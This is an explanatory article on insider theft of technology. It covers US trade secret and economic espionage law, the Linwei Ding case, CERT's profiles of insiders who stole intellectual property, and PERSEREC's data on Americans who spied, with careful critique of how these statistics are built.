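# Insider theft of technology: frequency, motives and detection

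## What insider theft is and why it is hard to count

Insider theft of technology is the deliberate taking of a firm's confidential technical information by someone who has, or once had, authorized access to its systems or buildings. The information can be source code, a chemical formula or engineering drawings. At a company that trains artificial intelligence, it can be model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The thief may want the information for a rival, their own company or a foreign state. Researchers have studied such thefts for decades, mostly in the United States, but have not produced a reliable count.

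Much of the vocabulary comes from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insiders since 2001. CERT defines an insider as an employee, contractor or other business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets (Osterritter, 2022, *Understanding Insider Risk*). This includes former staff, such as an engineer who resigned last month but whose login still works. "Insider threat" also covers fraud, sabotage, workplace violence and accidents (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*), so a figure for "insider incidents" is a poor guide to how much technology employees steal. Definitions of the theft itself vary too. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a CERT study of thefts for foreign beneficiaries, defines it as an insider's use of information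 technology to steal proprietary information, which on its face excludes someone who takes only a paper notebook.

Only some confidential files are trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or engineering information can qualify, in any medium, if it meets certain conditions. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists three (*23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*). The information must be secret, meaning that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. And it must have economic value because it is secret. A novel compilation can qualify even if every fact in it is well known. But a firm that left its designs on an open server may have suffered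 a theft in the everyday sense and still have no trade secret to defend in court.

### Whistleblowing, leaks and know-how

An employee who copies documents to expose wrongdoing may trigger the same security alerts as a thief. US law distinguishes the two by where the documents go and why. The whistleblower provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives immunity under federal and state trade secret law to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosure in a sealed court filing and lets an employee use the secret, again under seal, in a lawsuit over retaliation. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 ruling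 in Pennsylvania. An employer had accused a dismissed manager of keeping trade secrets and passing some to her attorney, and the court held that the immunity covered what she had done. However, she had made the disclosure under a court order, so the ruling is weak evidence of how far the protection extends.

Journalists are not on the list of protected recipients. A leak to the press differs from theft in its purpose, since the leaker wants to inform the public rather than help a rival build a product. Whether the law treats the two differently depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. The general crime of trade secret theft requires an intent to convert the secret to somebody else's economic benefit, which a leaker who wants only publicity would seem to lack. The civil definition has no such requirement. A person misappropriates a secret if they disclose it without consent, knowing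 that they had a duty to keep it. So a firm may be able to sue a leaker whom prosecutors would struggle to charge. Some cases are hard to classify as either leaks or theft. Osterritter describes a helper, informally taken on by a relative at a document-copying company, who stole and posted a technology firm's trade secrets and design notes. The loss was about $25 million, and the account mentions no rival or buyer.

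The hardest distinction to draw is between an employee's skills and the trade secrets they remember. People change jobs and take what they have learned with them, and mostly this is lawful. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, employees keep their personal skills, talents and abilities, even those they developed on the job. But a fact that an employee memorised at work can be a trade secret if it meets the three conditions. An engineer who has become good at finding faults in chips may use that ability anywhere, but may be taking a secret by reciting a former employer's unpublished formula, even without copying a file. The new employer may also have worked out the formula independently or by taking apart a finished product, both of which are lawful under the U.S. Code.

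### What a plaintiff or a prosecutor must prove

For most of the history of trade secrets, the owner of a stolen secret could sue under state law. *Snapshot of Trade Secret Developments* reports that every state but New York, 49 in all, has adopted a version of a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* lets owners sue in federal court as well. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* explains that this federal right adds to the state laws without replacing them, and that it applies where the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

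In the federal suit, the owner has to show misappropriation. This can mean acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. It can also mean disclosing or using the secret without consent in similar circumstances. "Reason to know" is fairly easy for the plaintiff to prove, and it lets a firm sue the new employer as well as the person who left.

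Criminal charges come under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offences. Section 1832 defines the general offence. According to the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets*, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

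Section 1831 covers economic espionage. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage* requires that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which means any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A state-owned company can therefore qualify. This element is demanding, but there is no injury or commerce requirement. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Zheng*, 113 F.4th 280 (2024), that a strategic, tactical or reputational benefit is enough, so the benefit need not be money.

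Courts have described the required link to a foreign state differently. The Ninth Circuit's commentary recommends its jury instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". The court in *Zheng* held that the statute does not require proof of such activity, and San Francisco trial judge Vince Chhabria reached the same view in an order reported by Courthouse News. On either reading, a thief who acts alone and hopes to please a government is harder to convict under section 1831 than one with a handler, because intent usually has to be inferred from circumstances.

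Chhabria's order came in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and the case later showed how much the choice of section matters. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking Google's AI secrets. *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, from Reuters, reports that Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts in August and let the theft counts stand. The espionage counts had carried up to 15 years in prison each, and the theft counts carry up to 10. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's reasoning that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come, by late 2023, to want to make money off the Chinese government. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria had also doubted that Ding's conduct in September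 or October could prove what he intended in April, when he was still uploading files (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*). Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors charging an attempt or a conspiracy under either section do not have to show that the information was a trade secret. They can instead show that the defendant reasonably believed it was. The record therefore includes some criminal cases in which nobody proved that a secret existed, let alone that it reached anyone.

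### A list of motives with a gap in it

Discussions of why insiders steal often start from MICE, a list of motives taken from the study of spies: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces the list's first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. Money covers greed, but also needs such as paying a relative's medical bills. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Coercion works through blackmail or fear, and a coerced spy tends to do as little as possible. Levchenko seems to have meant ego as a taste for challenge and excitement, although later writers extended it to cover resentment and self-importance.

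Charney and Irvin think the list has limited value for predicting who will spy. They argue that its categories are very general and based on common sense rather than research, and that analysts may be tempted to force a person into one of them ("Ames was greedy"). In 1992 a Defense Department research centre drew on 120 espionage cases to add disgruntlement, the wish to please another person, and thrills or self-importance, in effect dividing ego into parts.

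None of these versions includes stealing to advance a career. That is a serious gap for corporate theft, because nearly all the insiders whom Collins and colleagues studied stole to give a competitor an advantage or to start a business. This motive differs from money because a person who takes design files to a new job may never be paid for them. The reward may instead be starting the job with something useful to offer, or having a product on the first day of a start-up. Most of the insiders in that study took the material shortly before resigning or moving to another position, whereas the classic spy stays in the job and keeps passing on material.

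### From a theft to a statistic

A theft must pass through several stages before it appears in any figures. First, somebody must notice it, which is harder than with stolen goods because the owner still has the original. Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer who supplied his employer's secrets to an organisation in his country of birth for more than five years, in return for over $150,000. The employer found out when it interviewed one of that organisation's former workers for a job.

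Then somebody must trace the loss to a person, which is hard because insiders tend to use access they already have, so the copying looks like ordinary work. Next, the firm has to tell someone outside. It may prefer to dismiss the employee, get the files back and say nothing, since a lawsuit costs money and lets customers know about the loss. If it does sue or go to the police, the claim must still be proved in court, and a criminal case also needs a prosecutor to bring charges. Those charges may later be dropped, which means that a tally of convictions leaves out some cases that were charged. In July 2026, for example, the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage charges against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

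Leaving the court's verdict aside, the stages reduce to a short formula:

recorded cases = thefts × share noticed and traced × share reported or sued over

In a hypothetical example, if insiders commit 100 thefts, firms notice and trace 30% of them, and 20% of those become public, the public record holds 100 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 cases. A researcher starts with those 6 cases and needs both percentages to estimate the total. Six cases would imply 20 thefts if the percentages were 60% and 50%, but 600 if both were 10%.

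Both shares are hard to estimate. A survey can help with the second by asking firms about incidents they never made public, but firms cannot report thefts they failed to notice. CERT relies on documented incidents instead. Gardner and colleagues describe its repository as containing more than 3,000 publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. They defend this as one of the most reliable ways to get data in a field that has little of it, which seems right for learning how a theft unfolds. The repository is less suited to counting thefts, because it leaves out any that went unnoticed, stayed private or did not end in a court finding against the insider.

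Some kinds of theft are more likely to be recorded than others, so the recorded cases are not representative of all thefts. This is called selection bias. Suppose that half of 100 thieves take files to a rival and half pass them on quietly while staying in their jobs. Suppose also that 10% of the first group are recorded, because a former employer sees a suspiciously similar product, but only 2% of the second. The record then shows five thefts for a rival and one quiet one. Anyone relying on those six cases would conclude that more than 80% of insiders steal for a rival, when the true share is half.

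Counts of the methods insiders use are also skewed towards those that leave evidence. Email was the most common channel in the incidents that Gardner and colleagues tabulate, with 141 cases, and word of mouth came fifth with 42. Insiders may prefer email, but it also leaves a copy on the company's server, while a conversation leaves no record, so the same ranking could appear even if talking were more common. Careless thieves will be over-represented too, because they leave more evidence. The judge in Ding's case called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026), and a more disciplined thief might never have been taken to court.

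Which thefts become known also depends on where investigators look. Airport searches exposed two of the insiders studied by Collins and colleagues, who were both carrying one-way tickets abroad. An engineer who takes the same files to a domestic competitor passes no such checkpoint, so the known cases may overstate the share of thefts that send technology abroad. Foreign agents who stay in their jobs and go unnoticed have the opposite effect.

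## CERT's file of insiders who stole intellectual property

CERT began collecting insider cases in 2001, in a joint study with the US Secret Service that produced close to 150. By February 2011 the file held more than 550 (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*). CERT sorts the cases into sabotage of computer systems, fraud, theft of intellectual property, national-security espionage and miscellaneous. It counts price lists and sales plans as intellectual property, as well as source code and formulas.

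The cases come mostly from public sources. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, describe searching legal databases for court records, and news databases and the web for press reports. They kept a case if the crime took place in the United States, prosecutors brought it before a US court, and the material was good enough to show what had happened. They did not require a conviction. The original *Spotlight On* study (Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009; updated by Collins and colleagues, 2013) summarises ten cases. At the time, five had ended in convictions, three were awaiting trial, one defendant had fled while on bail, and one case had collapsed for lack of evidence that the material was proprietary. CERT's early figures on insiders who "stole" may therefore include people who were accused but never convicted.

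*Insider Threat Control* (Hanley and Montelibano, 2011) reports that CERT's file held 86 thefts of intellectual property in October 2011, in a file of more than 600 cases. Hanley and colleagues had counted 83 in February. The number of frauds rose from 168 to 238 over the same period, and this uneven growth more likely reflects what the staff were cataloguing than what insiders were doing. Leaving out espionage, thefts of intellectual property made up about a fifth of the cases classified by type in February and a sixth in October, but neither share shows how common such theft is. By 2013 the file had grown to more than 700 cases.

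### The 48 prosecuted insiders

The fullest profile comes from the 48 thefts that Moore and colleagues analysed in 2011. Of the insiders, 92% were men and 56% held technical jobs. Three-quarters still worked for the victim when they took the material, and 65% had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company. Hanley and colleagues used finer job categories for a sample of 50 thefts from the same file. Engineers and scientists accounted for 44% of the sample, managers for 18%, salespeople for 14% and programmers for 10%.

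None of the thefts of intellectual property in CERT's file involved a system administrator, though a few involved other IT staff. Administrators can often reach more of a firm's data than anyone else, but *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, excerpted on InformIT, calls it a misconception that they are the biggest threat of this kind. The book concedes that administrators may be stealing without getting caught, which is plausible because an administrator who controls the logs may also be able to edit them.

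Of the 48 insiders, 38 (79%) took material from their own area of work, but fewer than half (23) had helped to develop what they took. Insiders took trade secrets, such as product designs and formulas, in 52% of the cases that Hanley and colleagues sampled, internal business information in 30% and source code in 20%. Programmers often said that they owned the code they had written and could take it with them.

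Insiders in that sample most often removed the material through work email or on removable media (30% each), followed by remote access to the network (28%). However, Hanley and colleagues picked the 50 cases from 64 because the events would probably have left technical traces. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how often insiders take out paper documents, which happened in only four cases.

Of the 48 insiders, 21 (44%) had signed an agreement about the ownership of intellectual property and still took the material. This figure does not show whether such agreements work, because the file covers only thieves and gives no signing rate for their honest colleagues. If 90% of engineers sign one, for example, a rate of 44% among thieves would suggest that people who sign are less likely to steal.

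### What the 30-day finding measures

CERT's publications repeatedly report that insiders who steal intellectual property tend to do so around the time they leave. In the 2011 analysis, 27 of the 48 (56%) stole within a month of leaving. Across all the crimes in CERT's file, including fraud and sabotage, the share was 9%.

The publications define the window differently. In the 2011 analysis, the 56% refers to theft within one month of "resignation" in the main table but of "departure" in the appendix. Hanley and Montelibano write of the 30 days before "termination". In 2013 Collins and colleagues described the window as 30 days before or after leaving, which makes it twice as long. The choice of event can also change the count, because a theft on the last day of two months' notice falls within a month of departure but not of resignation.

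Collins and colleagues describe a convicted automotive engineer whose case would count as theft within a month of leaving, although it began nearly two years before the engineer left. The engineer first downloaded design specifications to help in a job search. The night before leaving for good, the engineer copied thousands more documents, valued at over $20 million, to an external drive, and sent a resignation letter only after moving abroad to the new job.

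Stated cautiously, the finding is that a little over half of 48 prosecuted insiders took at least some of the material within about a month of leaving. They did not necessarily take all of it then, and 14 of the 48 had started more than a month before they left. The finding also does not measure how likely a departing employee is to steal. If 1,000 people leave a firm and only one of them steals, by copying files in the final week, all of the firm's thefts happen within a month of leaving, even though 99.9% of the leavers took nothing.

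Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to measure the timing more carefully in a later CERT paper, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*. They looked at the time between an insider's last confirmed theft and departure. Their preliminary estimate was that a review of the last two months of employment could catch about 70% of the thieves. But the estimate depends on a reviewer recognising theft among ordinary work, and they left how to do that for later research. They also assumed that most of the harm comes after departure, which would not be true of someone who had been supplying a rival for years.

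### The Entitled Independent

Moore and colleagues describe two typical paths to theft. They assign 27 of the 48 cases to one of them, the Entitled Independent, who acts mostly alone and takes material to a new job or a side business. They drew each path as a system dynamics model, a diagram in which arrows show how one factor raises or lowers another over time. The arrows are hypotheses that nobody had fitted to data.

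The path to theft starts with an employee who wants to contribute. As the employee puts time into a product, he or she feels a growing sense of owning it, especially if already inclined to feel entitled. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One of the researchers met an employee at serious risk of stealing whose managers had said his work saved the company "millions of dollars". The employee becomes dissatisfied when the firm refuses a request, often for a raise, a promotion or a move, or threatens layoffs. He or she then feels less loyal and looks for another job. A job offer strengthens the wish to take the files, and the employee copies them shortly before leaving, usually with little planning. In one case, an insider who had been refused a raise took the client database and, on the way out, threatened to put the company out of business.

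The story is plausible, but the evidence for several of its steps is thin. Moore and colleagues found expressed dissatisfaction in only 9 of the 27 cases. They had interviews for some cases but mostly inferred entitlement from the 60% of these insiders who had either helped to develop the material or signed an agreement about who owned it. Only 10 of the 27 had helped to develop what they took. Signing an agreement is an odd measure of entitlement, because a person who signs away ownership and then takes the files may feel entitled to them or may not care about the agreement.

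The purpose of the theft is often unclear as well. About a third of these insiders used the material to get a new job or to help a new employer. Another 10 took it in case they ever needed it, so a job offer might explain when they copied the files but not what they meant to do with them.

Only six of the 27 insiders explicitly deceived their employer. Moore and colleagues suggest that the rest saw nothing wrong in what they did. They may also have had little need to lie, since most of them took files from their own area of work. Insiders who lied well may never have been taken to court, and so may be missing from the file.

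### The Ambitious Leader

The other 21 cases follow the Ambitious Leader model, in which someone recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose. In 52% of them, the insider planned a competing product or meant to win over the victim's clients, and in 38% the insider was working with a competitor. The remaining two cases (10%) involved selling the information.

According to InformIT's excerpt, CERT's researchers expected insiders to steal for money and were surprised that so few sold what they took. The low number is partly due to definitions. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009), an earlier analysis of 35 cases, left out insiders who sold information, and CERT usually classifies the theft of credit card numbers as fraud.

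This path also begins with insiders working on a product and feeling that they own it, but the promise of a larger reward motivates the leader, rather than dissatisfaction. The leader plans the theft and finds that no single person has access to everything the plan requires. In 52% of the cases, the lead insider had authorised access to only part of the target. The leader then recruits colleagues or asks for wider access. One insider had been sending documents to a company abroad for almost two years when she asked her supervisor for a place on a sensitive project, weeks before she left the country. The group collects material over a longer period and has more to hide. At a securities firm, the head of the public finance department had his staff collect documents for a competitor, sent in resignations for all of them over one weekend, and started work with them at the competitor the following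 week.

Moore and colleagues add that people become less likely to back out as they invest more time in the plan. They take this idea from psychological research on sunk costs and admit that they cannot be sure it applies to these cases. In their main example, a job-hunting employee met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant at first but sent more and more confidential material as the friendship grew.

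The table below compares the two groups. The percentages are those of Moore and colleagues, and the counts follow from them.

| Feature of the case | Entitled Independent (27) | Ambitious Leader (21) | All (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 9 (33%) | 2 (10%) | 11 (23%) |
| Disregarded a signed agreement | 11 (41%) | 10 (48%) | 21 (44%) |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 9 (33%) | 15 (71%) | 24 (50%) |
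| Took material from own area of work | 20 (74%) | 18 (86%) | 38 (79%) |
| Helped to develop the material | 10 (37%) | 13 (62%) | 23 (48%) |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 5 (19%) | 9 (43%) | 14 (29%) |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 14 (52%) | 13 (62%) | 27 (56%) |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 6 (22%) | 9 (43%) | 15 (31%) |

The widest gap is in planning, but this follows partly from how the researchers sorted the cases, since recruiting people takes planning. Moore and colleagues conclude that Entitled Independents are more likely than Ambitious Leaders to take material from their own work. In their table, however, both measures of who developed the material show the opposite, although the groups are so small that the differences could be chance.

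The word "leader" also doesn't fit many of the cases. An insider colluded with another insider in about 19% of the 48 cases, or nine, so at least 12 of the 21 cases in the Ambitious Leader group had no second insider. Moore and colleagues could include them because they also counted recruitment by an outsider, and treated the wish to help a foreign country or company as implicit recruitment. They put all 12 thefts with a foreign beneficiary in this group, so the profile largely describes people who took technology abroad.

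### Thefts that benefited foreign governments and firms

Those 12 cases are 25% of the 48. In the larger 2013 file of about 700 cases, Collins and colleagues found 29 in which an insider used information technology to steal from an organisation in the United States for a beneficiary abroad. That is about 4%, but the file also includes fraud and sabotage, so 25% is the better figure for the foreign share of known thefts. Collins and colleagues also excluded classified and export-controlled information, which leaves out much of the defence technology that a foreign government might want.

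The insiders in the 29 cases differ from others most clearly in their jobs. More than 70% were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for a domestic organisation. In 22 cases the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. The thefts also look more deliberate. The insider planned the theft in 26 cases and tried to conceal it in 27, for example by lying in an exit interview or logging in as somebody else. Eighteen insiders took material from both within and outside their own jobs.

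Foreign recruitment is hard to establish in many of these cases. Collins and colleagues class 18 as externally influenced, but in only six did the foreign organisation clearly make the first contact and supply money or technical means. In the other 12, the organisation knew something of what the insider was doing, but it is unclear who approached whom. In the 11 cases not classed as externally influenced, the insider made the offer, hoping for a job or personal gain, and got no apparent help with the theft.

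These 11 cases also weaken an earlier claim about motive. In 2011 Moore and colleagues wrote that in all the foreign cases, the insiders' loyalty to their native country had outweighed their loyalty to their employer. Two years later, Collins and colleagues fitted only 19 of their 29 cases to the Ambitious Leader model and the other 10 to the Entitled Independent. Of the 11 insiders who had made the approach themselves, only five stole for an organisation in their country of birth. Birthplace is also weak evidence of loyalty, because an engineer may have contacts and job prospects there. In the ten cases that Spooner and colleagues summarised in 2009, four groups of insiders were setting up a business and the other six were taking the material to a new employer, both of which an insider could have done at home.

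Collins and colleagues say that theft for a foreign organisation costs the victim four times as much on average as theft for a domestic one. Two of the 29 cases caused estimated damage of more than $100 million each, and another involved a formula that had cost over half a billion dollars to develop. Across all the intellectual property thefts in CERT's file, InformIT gives a mean actual loss of about $13.5 million and a median of $337,000, so a few very large cases account for most of the total. A handful of foreign cases could therefore produce the fourfold difference.

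Estimates of potential loss are even less certain, because they can include harm that never occurred. Spooner and colleagues describe a researcher who downloaded thousands of documents, more than ten times as many as the next-heaviest user. The documents were valued at several hundred million dollars. He was copying them to a laptop at his new employer, a foreign competitor, when the authorities had the company seize it. The company returned the material, and a court convicted him.

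### How far the profile can be trusted

Moore and colleagues warn that their findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other thefts. They developed the two models through group discussion of the cases, and they say that other interpretations are possible. Because the models were built from these 48 cases, testing them would require new ones. The researchers proposed random sampling from larger populations as future work.

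The 2009 and 2011 editions report similar results, but they are not independent confirmation of each other because they draw on the same file and even retell some of the same cases. The foreign share was 26% in the first and 25% in the second, and Ambitious Leaders planned more in both. The share who stole within a month of resigning fell from 65% to 56% as the sample grew. If the 48 cases include the earlier 35, only about a third of the added insiders stole that close to resigning. The 2009 paper is also inconsistent in places. Its appendix gives the foreign share as 21%, not 26%, and the paper says both that 80% of Entitled Independents had no specific plans for the material and that 44% had none.

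Cases that never reach a court are a larger problem. Hanley and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which organisations said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or the police. The survey covered all kinds of insider event, so the figure for theft alone could be higher or lower. A firm is probably more willing to go to court over a valuable design that has reached a competitor than over a folder somebody kept just in case. If so, the file overstates both the usual loss and the share of insiders with a definite plan.

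Court records and press reports also omit details, especially about motive. A prosecutor can prove that an engineer copied source code without asking whether the firm had refused the engineer a raise. The figure of 23% for insiders who showed signs of dissatisfaction is therefore better read as a minimum. Details that matter to the prosecution, such as a false statement at an exit interview, are more likely to be recorded.

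Another limit of the detailed profile is that its cases date from before mid-2013, and methods change quickly. Hanley and colleagues noticed that insiders using removable media mostly copied files to CDs before 2005 and later moved to thumb drives and external hard drives. CERT's file has since grown to the more than 3,000 cases that Gardner and colleagues describe. Email was still the most common channel in the incidents they tabulate, which agrees with the earlier work on methods, but a ranking of channels cannot show whether the 30-day pattern or the two models hold for newer cases.

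*The prince of insiders*, a more recent academic paper, objects that researchers typically treat malicious insiders as a single group and often regard them as disgruntled. CERT had already partly avoided the first mistake by using two models, and its figures give some support to the second objection. Even if many grievances went unrecorded, the Ambitious Leaders had a motive that did not depend on a grievance, so a firm that watched only its unhappy employees could easily miss them.

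## Defence-industry employees who spied

Research on American spies covers some of the classified and export-controlled information that CERT's study of thefts for foreign beneficiaries left out. The main source is PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. The department founded it in 1986 after the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. The first report on the database, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covered 209.

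Some of the people added had begun spying decades earlier but became known late, and others were added because PERSEREC broadened its definition of espionage. The increase of 92 therefore doesn't show how many people took up spying after 1992.

### Who is in the database

PERSEREC's database covers people convicted of spying, attempting to spy or conspiring to spy, and people who killed themselves before a court could try or sentence them. It also includes people who defected, died early in an investigation or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. Others in the database pleaded guilty to lesser offences, such as mishandling classified documents. Prosecutors increasingly charge people as unregistered agents of a foreign power, which is easier to prove than espionage, so PERSEREC also counts those defendants if there is evidence that they collected information and meant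 to pass it on.

The database includes only American citizens, so it leaves out people like Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who carried documents to China for one of the listed spies and pleaded guilty to aiding him. The same patterns may not hold for a company's foreign staff.

Herbig worked mostly from press reports, books and court papers, and acknowledges that some spies have never been caught or publicly identified. She groups the 209 people by when they began spying, rather than when they were caught, into the early Cold War (1947–1979), the 1980s, and 1990–2015.

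Few of the spies in Herbig's study worked for defence companies. Only 30 worked for government contractors, compared with 85 people in uniform and 46 civil servants. Another 46 had jobs with no obvious connection to espionage, such as truck driver or pizza parlour clerk, and the jobs of two are unknown. Contractors' share rose from 11% in the 1980s to 21% after 1990, which Herbig links to the government's greater use of contractors after the attacks of September 2001. Three-quarters of the 67 recent spies were civilians, but only 15 were civil servants. Herbig's summary mistakenly gives the three-quarters figure for civil servants alone.

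Herbig's tables of motives, pay and length of spying do not separate contractors from soldiers and officials. The figures below therefore describe American spies in general, and engineers at defence firms may differ. The percentages are calculated from Herbig's counts and exclude cases where the relevant information is missing.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
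|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for a government contractor | 8 (12%) | 8 (11%) | 14 (21%) |
| Money was the only motive | 20 (29%) | 26 (35%) | 7 (10%) |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties were the only motive | 8 (12%) | 3 (4%) | 9 (13%) |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
| Volunteered | 34 of 67 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 of 66 (59%) |
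| Received no payment | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |

### From money towards divided loyalties

PERSEREC uses "divided loyalties" to mean a commitment to another country or cause that an American puts before the United States. It was the only or main motive for 18% of those who began spying in the 1980s and 36% of those who began after 1990. The share who spied only or mainly for money fell from 64% to 37%. Among those who began after 1990, 25 people spied for money and 24 because of divided loyalties.

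The apparent size of the shift from money to divided loyalties depends on which motives are counted. A sole motive is the only one PERSEREC's coders found for a person, and a primary motive is the most important of several. If only sole motives are counted, divided loyalties have already overtaken money, by nine people to seven. If minor motives are included, money still leads, having played a part for 37 of the 67 recent spies (55%), compared with 30 (45%) for divided loyalties.

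Summaries can easily confuse the share of motives with the share of spies. Herbig's own summary gives money as a motive for 28% of the recent group, but that figure is a share of motives. The 67 spies had 134 motives between them, and 37 of those were money. Reading the 28% as a share of spies makes money look about half as common a motive as it was.

Money became less common as a sole motive partly because sole motives of every kind became less common. Coders found a single motive for 65% of the first group but only 33% of the most recent. Later spies may have had more complicated motives, or the press may have covered them in more detail. Coders had to judge from written accounts which motive came first, and some of those accounts relied on what the spies said about themselves after their arrest.

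Herbig gives three reasons for the rise in divided loyalties: travel and the internet make it easier to keep up ties abroad, more people with foreign ties hold sensitive jobs, and the database now covers more kinds of offence. Classic espionage, in which someone passes national-security information to a foreign government, made up 95% of cases in the 1980s and 78% after 1990. The other cases include leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and economic espionage. One of the newer entries is John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor working on an Air Force drone subcontract, who let students from China and Iran work on export-controlled research after being warned that this was illegal. Adding people like Roth can change the mix of motives in the database even if the motives of classic spies stay the same.

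Sixty-seven people is a small group. Even if they were a random sample, the 36% for divided loyalties would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. They are not, and some of the cases are connected. The authorities arrested five of the 67, all listed as working for Cuba, within three days in September 1998. If those five had the same main motive, a single operation would account for seven percentage points of that motive's share. The shift since the 1980s is probably too large to be chance alone, but money and divided loyalties are so close that their order could easily have been reversed.

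### Foreign ties

In the recent group, 58% had foreign connections (business or professional contacts, or acquaintances, abroad), compared with 19% of those who began in the 1980s. The share with cultural ties to another country, such as speaking its language at home, rose from 15% to 51%. The table groups people without such ties with people whose ties are unknown, so better records would also raise these figures.

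Two-thirds of the recent spies were born in the United States. The number of spies motivated by divided loyalties rose by 12 between the last two periods, and naturalised citizens accounted for nine of the 12. Herbig argues that the increase should not be put down only to naturalised citizens, noting that 13 of the 30 recent spies with this motive were born in the country. These counts do not show how likely a naturalised citizen is to spy, and CERT's figures on departing employees have the same limitation.

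### Volunteers, pay and length of spying

In all three periods, more spies volunteered than were recruited, though the numbers were almost equal in the first. The recruiters were often friends or relatives, who brought in 11 of the 27 recruits who began spying after 1990. Foreign intelligence services brought in the other 16.

Most of the recent spies earned nothing. Three people who began spying before 1980 and one who began in the 1980s made at least $1 million, but nobody who began later did. Many of the recent spies who went unpaid may still have wanted money. Across all three periods, the authorities stopped about half of the unpaid spies (46 of 94) before they handed anything over. Another 24 acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

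The share of known spies who were stopped before passing anything was highest in the 1980s, at 39%, when many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and failed. After 1990, 28% were stopped before passing anything and another 21% spied for less than a year, together about half of the known spies from that period.

The share of spies who spied for five years or more has fallen from 37% to 18%, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage. The decline may be partly an illusion, because a person who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a person who started in 1995 and remains undetected is not in the data. For example, Herbig dates the spying of two engineers, Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung, from 1983 and 1979, but the FBI did not search their homes until 2005 and 2006. A report written in 2004 would have missed both men and counted two fewer long careers in the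 earlier groups.

### Bell, Cavanagh and Gowadia

Herbig's list of the 209 includes three other aerospace engineers: William Holden Bell of Hughes Aircraft, Thomas Cavanagh of Northrop, and Noshir Gowadia, who worked for Northrop and then as a consultant. For each, the list gives the dates, the recipients and whether he volunteered, but not what he took, his motive or how investigators found him.

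Bell spied for Poland for about two years and eight months, from his recruitment in October 1978 to his arrest in June 1981. Poland may not have been the final user of what he supplied, because Eastern Bloc countries routinely passed American secrets to the Soviet Union. A firm like Bell's employer could therefore lose its technology to a much more capable state than the one that had recruited its engineer.

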